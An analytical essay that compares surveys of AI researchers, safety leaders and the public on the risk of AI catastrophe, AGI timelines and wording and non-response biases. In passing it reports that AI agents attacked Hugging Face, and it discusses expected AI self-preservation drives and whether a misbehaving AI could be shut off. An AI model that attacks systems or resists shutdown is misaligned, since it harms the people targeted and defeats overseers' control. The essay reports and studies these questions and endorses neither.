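Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in October 2025. They tried to contact everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found contact details for about 20,000 people. They offered participants $50 and sent many reminders. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The survey ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, and 2,778 people took it, a response rate of 15 percent.

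AI Impacts showed most questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents so that a short questionnaire could cover many subjects. On average, 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. Some critics saw the small totals for particular questions and mistakenly concluded that people had skipped them.

Nearly everyone answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Everyone also received a more general question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist one day and divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The medians and means in the table come from an earlier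 version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
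| Chance that high-level machine intelligence turns out extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The mean answer to the second version was 3.2 points higher than to the first, a difference so large that chance alone would produce it in fewer than one in a hundred such surveys. It should not have been higher, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

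The medians make this effect look bigger than it was. Many people seem to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when only a few answer differently. Here, 47 percent of one group and 51 percent of the other answered 10 percent or more.

Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Fifty-five percent of respondents said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can attribute public concern to misunderstandings and still think there is a 5 percent chance of disaster.

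According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 said researchers saw a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines were a little misleading, because the 5 percent also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power. Grace concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that nobody knows how much of the 5 percent refers to extinction, and that it may be a small part.

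### Did researchers become more worried?

The researchers surveyed gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of an extremely bad outcome in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Their median estimate for an extremely good outcome fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022 and was still 10 percent in 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean estimate for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents who put the chance at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent.

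That fall is surprising, because between the two surveys ChatGPT appeared and the heads of the leading companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction. The direct questions about extinction and disempowerment did not show the same fall. The mean answer rose from 15.7 to 16.2 percent for the first version and fell from 20.5 to 19.4 percent for the second, but only about 150 people had answered each version in 2022. The safest reading is that researchers' fear of catastrophe changed little.

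Their expectations about timing changed much more. In 2022 the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of being feasible by 2060, almost the same as in 2016. In 2023 the date was 2047, with a 10 percent chance by 2027. Respondents' estimates of the risk apparently did not rise even though the expected date was 13 years earlier, which suggests they did not think an early arrival made disaster much more likely.

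Other surveys of researchers have produced lower or vaguer figures. Grace and colleagues report that the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent in Baobao Zhang's 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. In 2022, 36 percent of 327 computational linguists agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In the forecasting tournament that year, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent.

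### Human-level AI and the need for safety research

The 2047 date is uncertain because the answers depended on how the question was worded. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. It asked the other half how likely high-level machine intelligence was within a given number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. The first group's answers implied a 50 percent chance by 2040, 17 years after the survey, while the second group's implied a 50 percent chance by 2057, 34 years after it.

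Asking about every *occupation* instead of every *task* made an even bigger difference. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the 50 percent date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why they aren't, but the occupation question came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and thinking about real jobs may have made people more cautious.

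Respondents were also divided about an intelligence explosion. The median respondent gave about an even chance that AI Impacts' description of the argument was broadly correct: if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. But the median respondent gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching human level, and a 60 percent chance within 30 years.

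Researchers agreed far more about safety research, which the questionnaire defined as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its abilities. The share who wanted society to give it a higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. The questionnaire's examples included work on making AI easier to understand as well as on existential risk, so respondents could support a higher priority without fearing extinction.

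The result most relevant to urgency has had less attention. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable machine will do exactly what people tell it, even when they wanted something else. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on *today* than other problems. In 2023, then, many researchers accepted that the danger was serious without accepting that it was urgent, which was consistent because human-level machines seemed decades away.

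They also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. Three years later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may well have shifted, though the two surveys had different questions and respondents.

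### Did the questions assume the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part. He complained that many of the questions assumed the danger they were supposed to measure.

This is partly right. The general question tells people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so the answers are conditional. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that anyone will ever build it, and a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do. That person puts the overall chance of such an outcome from these machines at 2.5 percent. The version about "human inability to control" AI suggests a particular disaster, and it did produce higher answers.

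The objection is weaker against the first version in the table, which does not mention loss of control and lets people answer zero. Grace adds in the FAQ that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up. The differences between the versions suggest that wording shifted the mean by a few points. But every version mentioned extinction, so these differences can't show what people would have said if none had.

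### Who did not answer?

Dietterich's refusal is also an example of non-response bias. If people who reject talk of existential risk tend to ignore a survey by AI Impacts, the results will overstate how worried researchers are.

The organisers have a stake in the subject. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* identifies Grace as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has campaigned for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. In 2022 she sent invitations with different logos and affiliations, including the Institute's, and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful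 experiment.

These replies are a good answer to any suggestion of dishonesty. The study has passed peer review, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes a new analysis by Tom Adamczewski, with open-source code that anyone can use to repeat the calculations. But people who care about a danger tend to ask about it, and neither peer review nor open code can correct for that. An organisation more worried about unemployment might instead have written three versions of a question about unemployment.

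Grace's best reply was to test whether an influx of worried people had raised the result. She looked only at respondents who said they had given the social impact of smarter-than-human machines little thought or very little (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this"). Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5 percent. Only about 10 percent of all respondents said they had thought about the subject a great deal, so committed safety researchers could not have produced the median by themselves.

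Other response biases ran in both directions. Women were about a third less likely than average to respond, and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but gave higher estimates of the risk. Of the 12 people who explained why they refused the 2024 survey, two wanted to prevent effects they expected from such research, such as drawing attention away from other problems.

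None of this rules out a moderate bias, which would be enough to move the median. Fifty-eight percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5 percent. If 48 percent of non-respondents held the same view, the median for everyone contacted would fall below 5 percent. But for the share in the whole group to fall to 20 percent, only about 13 percent of non-respondents could hold that view, which would make them very different from the people who answered. The finding that a large number of researchers take the possibility seriously is therefore much more reliable than the exact median of 5 percent.

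A response rate of 15 percent is not unusual for a survey this large. AI Impacts compares it with the 4 percent response rate of the University College London survey of AI researchers.

### Can AI researchers forecast this?

Grace's reply about respondents who had thought little about the question suggests that the 5 percent represents the field, but also that much of the field had hardly considered the question. This strengthens a different criticism, that experts on training neural networks are not necessarily experts on human extinction, and that nobody has past extinctions by AI to learn from.

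Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, and that the large effects of wording are evidence against the accuracy of their answers. They cite another study, which asked college graduates about the risk from AI. When the graduates were given examples of very unlikely events and asked for the risk as "1 in X", the estimates were nearly a million times lower than when the question was asked in the usual way. People who write "5 percent" may just mean "very unlikely".

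Grace doubts that this explains the ESPAI results. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to write a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1, not 5. If respondents were mistaking a tiny risk for a modest one, those who had thought a lot about the subject should have given lower estimates, but they gave similar or slightly higher ones. Both points are reasonable, but the survey did not test the "1 in X" wording on AI researchers, so it cannot rule this explanation out.

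AI has advanced faster in mathematics than the researchers forecast. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of being able to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals within 22 years, and to solve long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems within 27. Within three years, AI was proving important open conjectures. As evidence, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), a paper on extinction forecasts, cites the collection of results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026.

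They also expected AI that could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper to be 19 years away. By July 2026, the leading AI companies believed they "could be close to automating AI research", according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 of their employees. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

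Errors this large are a good reason to stop quoting 2047 as what AI researchers expect. They do not show whether the 5 percent estimate was too high or too low, because someone can misjudge when a machine will arrive and still be right about what it will do. But respondents who thought they had decades to solve Russell's problem might answer differently now. Some might raise their estimates because there is less time to prepare, and others might lower them because AI has become very capable without causing a catastrophe.

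Grace told New Scientist, according to the Washington Examiner, that the survey's precise figure matters much less than the fact that most researchers do not think the risk is tiny. The survey is good evidence against the frequent claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried, though it is poor evidence that the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent rather than 1 or 20.

### What do newer surveys add?

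Unlike the ESPAI, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in its results is more likely to mean that people have changed their minds. Its members answered a question about AGI in April and May 2026, well after the ESPAI but before the attack on Hugging Face and METR's November estimate that AI was speeding up its own development.

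LEAP's best-known result, about "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress, is disputed. The institute had to revise its description of the result because panellists had predicted their colleagues' answers, not the chance of each scenario. The question's wording does let the institute check the predictions by asking the panel in 2030.

But very different beliefs can produce the same average. A panel that was certain of moderate progress, but expected a fifth of its members to call it rapid anyway, would give an average of 20 percent for "rapid". So would a panel that saw a one in five chance of progress so fast that every member would call it rapid. The revised description is accurate but less useful, because readers can't tell from it what the experts think will happen. The scenarios also describe the speed of progress, not its consequences, so they give no estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

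*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates the chance of catastrophes much smaller than human extinction. It is a Delphi study, in which experts typically give estimates, see how the group answered and then revise them. The 272 experts considered 24 risks and gave 18 of them a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cost that much, so these figures aren't comparable to estimates of the chance of extinction. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85 percent. The real figure could be much lower, because one disaster, such as a huge cyberattack, might count under several of the risks.

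The highest survey estimates come from people who work on AI safety. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security who agreed to share their views. In February 2026, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. The median respondent gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033. The published summary of the extinction question does not mention AI, so the 25 percent may include other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

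Selection bias almost certainly raised the figure, because the attendees worked on preventing such a catastrophe, and few people make a career of that if they consider it very unlikely. Some attendees also answered after reading the event's agenda and memos, several of which emphasised the danger that people would use AI to seize power. The organisers acknowledged this in the comments but doubted that it had influenced the answers as much as a critic thought.

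The estimates of these 59 people deserve some weight, because they have probably thought about the question far more than most ESPAI respondents. But more thought does not seem to explain a gap as wide as 5 to 25 percent, because the ESPAI respondents who had thought most about the question gave estimates that were similar to those of other respondents or only slightly higher. A more likely explanation is that people who found the danger convincing went to work on it.

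The audience for Nate Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026 shows how much selection can matter. Hardly anyone there claimed to be an expert, but even before the talk the audience's median answer was in the 40–60 percent band, higher than the safety leaders'. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the first version in the ESPAI, so changes in the wording may also explain part of the gap between this audience and the ESPAI respondents, as may more than two years of AI progress.

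Estimates from individuals are harder still to interpret. After Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of catastrophe within a decade above 10 percent, newspapers collected higher figures from other researchers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* lists two. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The three figures cover different periods and rest on different assumptions, so their average would be meaningless. Newspapers are also much less likely to report on a researcher who puts the chance at 1 percent.

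## What worries AI researchers most, and how do they compare with the public?

Few AI researchers name human extinction when asked an open question about their greatest worry. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them reply in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 3 percent wrote about existential risk. Katja Grace's ESPAI could not have shown this, because all its questions about catastrophe mentioned extinction. The UCL result does not contradict the ESPAI's median estimate of a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, because the UCL survey asked what worries researchers most, while the ESPAI asked how likely they think catastrophe is.

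### How the UCL survey worked

The team found researchers through arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. The team collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four fields: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. The papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 and offered no payment. The sample included social scientists who study AI and scientists who apply it in other fields, but three quarters of the respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI. Seventy-seven percent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and a quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States.

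The open question was answered by 3,718 people. The team tried sorting the answers by topic with software, but this didn't help, so it sorted them by hand. One researcher divided a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. The team then revised the list to 51 and applied it to all the answers. The table shows the largest categories and some others relevant to the debate about catastrophe.

| Category | What it covers | Share of answers |
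|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People deliberately using AI to do harm | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | AI spreading false or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Jobs | AI replacing workers | 7.1% |
| Public understanding | Non-experts misunderstanding AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | Exaggerated claims about AI | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control | 4.0% |
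| Concentration of power | A few companies or people controlling AI | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | Advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm | 3.4% |
| Nothing | No worry at all | 1.4% |

The shares add up to about 137 percent because the team could put one answer in up to three categories. No single worry dominated. More researchers said their biggest worry was the public misunderstanding AI than said it was AI destroying humanity.

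The figure for existential risk depends partly on how the UCL team categorized the answers. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. The ESPAI's main question combined that outcome with extinction, but the UCL team put disempowerment in a separate category, which had 1 percent of the answers. Another 2 percent were about "advanced AI", such as superintelligence, and 1.6 percent were about safety in general. Adding these three categories to existential risk and to alignment and control gives 12 percent.

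Some answers probably fell into two or three of these categories, so the share of people who gave at least one such answer could be from 4 to 12 percent. Not all of these people had a catastrophe in mind. One respondent in the alignment category worried about people making important decisions with AI that might not serve their interests, which could describe a badly designed program for approving loans. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, acknowledges that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about alignment or control. Karanam did most of the sorting and says it involved subjective judgement. O'Donovan and colleagues report no test of whether a second person would have sorted the answers the same way.

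### What was Grace's criticism?

The team published its first results in March 2025 in *Visions, values, voices*, a report from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation. That October, in the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace acknowledged that the UCL survey was 53 percent larger than the 2023 ESPAI but called its methods worse in most relevant ways. She wrote that only 4 percent of the people invited had responded, compared with 15 percent for the ESPAI. She added that the team did not seem to have tried to reduce or measure non-response bias, had not been transparent about how it chose whom to survey, and had apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

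O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate as 7.6 percent. Both figures are correct, but they count different people:

- 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited started the survey (7.6 percent).
- 5,318 completed it (5.3 percent).
- 4,260 remained in the analysis (4.3 percent).

The ESPAI's 15 percent response rate counts everyone who answered any question, and 14 percent reached the last one. Grace's comparison of 4 percent with 15 is therefore a little unfair. It is fairer to compare 7.6 percent with 15, or 5.3 percent with 14. The ESPAI's response rate was still about twice as high or more in both comparisons.

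The 2026 paper answers two of the other complaints by describing how the team chose whom to invite and explaining that the analysis covers only people who completed the survey and ticked "yes" on the consent form. But it does not resolve the more important complaint about bias. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that respondents are unlikely to be perfectly typical, but they report no comparison with those who ignored the survey. Researchers interested in the social effects of AI may be keener to answer a survey from a centre for responsible innovation, just as those who fear extinction may be keener to answer one from AI Impacts.

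Bias of this kind would have to be large to overturn the main finding. Even if the people who did not answer were about three times as likely to name existential risk as those who did, it would still be the main worry of only about 10 percent of everyone invited.

O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking researchers for the probability of extinction, as the ESPAI does, treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, conceals how uncertain and divided they are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. An open question has the advantage of letting respondents choose the subject, which matters because the ESPAI's answers changed when its wording suggested a particular kind of disaster. But asking for one main worry hides respondents' other worries. Someone who is very afraid of extinction, but slightly more afraid of a dictator with AI, gives the same answer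 as someone who also fears a dictator most but thinks extinction is absurd.

### How can both 3 percent and 5 percent be right?

The share of people who name a danger as their main worry is a poor guide to how likely most people think it is. Suppose 100 researchers each see a 5 percent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and all of them are sure that it will spread misinformation. They could all name misinformation as their main worry, though their median probability of catastrophe would be 5 percent. Now suppose 97 researchers think a catastrophe is impossible and the other three see a 50 percent chance of one. Those three would probably name it as their main worry, but the median would be zero.

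It is harder to explain why someone who really believes in a 5 percent chance of extinction would worry more about anything else. In a world of about eight billion people, that chance amounts to an average of 400 million deaths. In the ESPAI, 47 percent of those who answered the main question put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more. At most 12 percent of the UCL answers concerned loss of control, so if the UCL respondents held similar views, at least 35 of every 100 saw such a chance and still named a different worry.

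There are several plausible reasons. People tend to worry about things that are close, likely or within their power to change. Misinformation was already a problem in 2024, while most researchers in the ESPAI had thought human-level machines were decades away. Some researchers may have been thinking mainly of disempowerment, which they might find less frightening than extinction. Many ESPAI respondents had hardly considered the subject before, so their 5 percent may have been a guess made for the survey rather than a belief that affects what they worry about. Similarly, most American voters who think extinction is likely still rank other issues higher.

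Grace writes in the FAQ that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about other issues than about extinction, which supports the UCL result. But neither team asked the same people both questions. Asking both, in random order, would show whether researchers who give high probabilities are more likely to name extinction as their main worry.

The UCL figure is good evidence that AI researchers as a group are not preoccupied with extinction, but poor evidence that they consider the danger negligible. Few homeowners would name fire as their main worry about their house, yet most insure against it. O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they offer the result as a reason for policymakers to work on the risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". That may be the right priority, but a ranking of worries does not measure how large each danger is.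 The ESPAI shows that most researchers do not rule out a catastrophe, but it does not show that they think about one often.

O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's sense. The researchers' worries fit that description, but their views on AGI fit it less well, since 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. The survey did not define AGI or give a date, so some may have meant a machine centuries away. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Yet those who thought it inevitable were also more likely to favor developing AI as quickly as possible.

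### Do researchers and the public fear the same things?

Researchers and the public disagree much more about AI's benefits than about its harms. The UCL team asked researchers some of the questions that Britain's Office for National Statistics had asked the public in 2023. Eighty-seven percent of researchers thought AI's benefits equaled or outweighed its risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public. Fewer than 1 percent of researchers, but 36 percent of the public, did not think AI could improve people's lives.

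Both groups chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers' next most common choice was reduced social interaction, and the public's was worse customer service. The researchers came from all over the world and answered a year later, so small differences between the groups mean little, but the team found that British researchers did not differ substantially from the other researchers.

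Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found much the same when it compared 1,013 AI experts with 5,410 American adults, all surveyed between August and October 2024. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed results on particular worries. The first two rows of the table compare the UCL researchers with the British public, and the others compare Pew's experts with American adults.

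| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI will have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to harm them personally than benefit them | 15% | 43% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
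| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |

"Highly concerned" here means extremely or very concerned. McClain and colleagues report seven specific concerns, but none is about extinction or loss of control, so Pew's results cannot show whether experts and the public differ on those two risks.

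Among specific harms, experts and the public disagree most about job losses. This may be because experts know more about what AI can do, or because they are less likely to be harmed by it. In Pew's survey, 76 percent of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. Sixty percent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. Working for a company might make people trust companies more, or people who already trust companies might be more willing to work for one.

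Despite their optimism, experts also tend to favor some limits on AI companies. Fifty-six percent of Pew's experts, and about six in ten of the public, were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. In the UCL survey, only a quarter of researchers thought companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images.

A third study may explain how researchers can be more positive than the public and yet worry about similar harms. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used a statistical method to group people who gave similar answers. The largest group of scientists, 41 percent, was "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public. A further 21 percent of scientists were simply positive, compared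 with 4 percent of the public, while 10 percent of scientists and 25 percent of the public were sceptical.

Assuming the sceptics saw high risks and few benefits, as their name suggests, about half of the scientists and 47 percent of the public saw high risks. But 62 percent of scientists saw high benefits, compared with 26 percent of the public. Scientists therefore seem no less worried than the public about what could go wrong, but they expect more good to come of AI.

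### Who counts as an expert?

These studies all compare the public with people who know about AI, but each chose those people differently. Pew Research Center (2025) invited people who lived in the United States and had spoken or published at any of 21 conferences, and 12 percent of those it identified completed the survey. The conferences included NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning research conference, as well as meetings on ethics and public policy and trade events such as the AI and Big Data Expo. A manager who spoke about using AI in a bank could therefore count as an expert. The ESPAI would have excluded that manager because it invited only people who had written research papers.

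Pew did not weight the experts' answers, since nobody knows the profession's overall make-up, so its totals depend on who replied. Sixty-three percent of the male experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 36 percent of the women. The overall figure was 56 percent, which implies that about three quarters of the respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50 percent, still nearly three times the public's 17 percent.

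Bao and colleagues wrote to corresponding authors whose papers are in Web of Science, an index of academic publications, and about 8 percent responded. The UCL team preferred arXiv because researchers in companies and government also use it. That choice affects some of the results. Among the UCL team's respondents, for example, 7 percent of those in companies worried most about hype, compared with 4 percent of the others. Company researchers were also more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks.

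O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey that defined experts as members of a professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and questioned 475 of them. Seventy-six percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Members who work on other approaches may well be more doubtful about scaling than the people who train the largest models, so this figure is not a measure of opinion inside the leading companies. Seventy-seven percent gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 percent to pursuing AGI directly. This result reflects members' goals for the field, not how dangerous they think AGI would be.

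The smallest study found the least optimistic experts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025, mostly in Europe. It recruited them through university mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, and counted as practitioners those who said they worked in AI and rated their own knowledge at least three out of five. Forty-six percent of the practitioners and 83 percent of the public took a negative view of AI's current effect on society. Both groups were most negative about its effect on the reliability of information. Because the samples were small and made up of volunteers, the percentages are not a good guide to opinion in either group, but here too the practitioners were more positive than the public and agreed with it about the worst harm.

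The UCL and Pew surveys are both from 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In 2024 there were already examples of misinformation, but worries about loss of control were mostly predictions. By late 2026 there were examples of both, so researchers' priorities may have changed. Asking UCL's open question again would show whether loss of control now ranks higher among their worries.

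## Why do well-informed people disagree so widely?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Both have technical knowledge, so something else must explain their disagreement. People worried about AI often suspect that sceptics have never studied the arguments, and sceptics suspect that worried people have mostly listened to each other. Some evidence bears on both suspicions.

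### Do sceptics know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports on a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. Of the 111 who replied, about two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

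Field asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements, and found two clusters of opinion: AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. In the first, respondents who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI and that catastrophic risks were overstated. In the second, respondents who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Many respondents held a mixture of the two views.

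Seventy-eight percent of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Field also asked about instrumental convergence, Bostrom's name for the claim that most goals give a machine reason to protect itself. The detailed results show that 21 percent of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The paper's summary instead gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it. Respondents who knew the concept were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity.

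The link is weak, with a correlation of −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried read about the subject, and anyone who takes a job in AI safety has to learn its vocabulary. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15 percent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. But only about 25 people knew the term well, which makes reverse causation hard to rule out. If those 25 included all the safety researchers, none of whom seems to have agreed, the figure for the rest of the 25 would be roughly a quarter.

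Field tried to change people's minds. Each respondent read one of four randomly chosen passages, such as an explanation of the danger by Stuart Russell or a magazine article that did not mention AGI. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. This counts a little against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument, though one short passage can't teach much. Half the respondents also expected self-preservation drives to emerge, so many had come across the idea or worked it out without knowing its technical name.

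### Paid to persuade each other

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people much longer to learn the arguments. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. The institute gave prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

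Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for distant questions the institute also asked participants to predict one another's answers and rewarded the most accurate predictions. The institute and Rose Hadshar report that the participants who did best at this tended to give lower estimates of the risk. But the superforecasters' advantage over the experts came mainly from predicting other superforecasters' answers, and many of them may have known each other.

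The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster at 1 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. They disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, including any collapse that left fewer than 5,000 people alive, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the median superforecaster gave about 2 percent.

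Four months of argument and the prospect of prizes changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk of soon being proved wrong. As evidence for the second explanation, they point out that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

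The first of these findings need not reflect a mistake, because someone who thinks only very capable machines are dangerous should expect little harm before such machines exist. The second is harder to explain that way, because it suggests that the most worried people misjudged how common their opinion was, as people might after spending a lot of time with others who share it.

Yet the two groups agreed more about how to divide resources than about the odds of a catastrophe. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among the threats, both gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster could think a catastrophe unlikely and still believe too few people were working to prevent it.

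### How have their forecasts fared?

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and both groups had underestimated AI. On four tests of AI's abilities, experts had given the actual results an average chance of 25 percent and superforecasters 10 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

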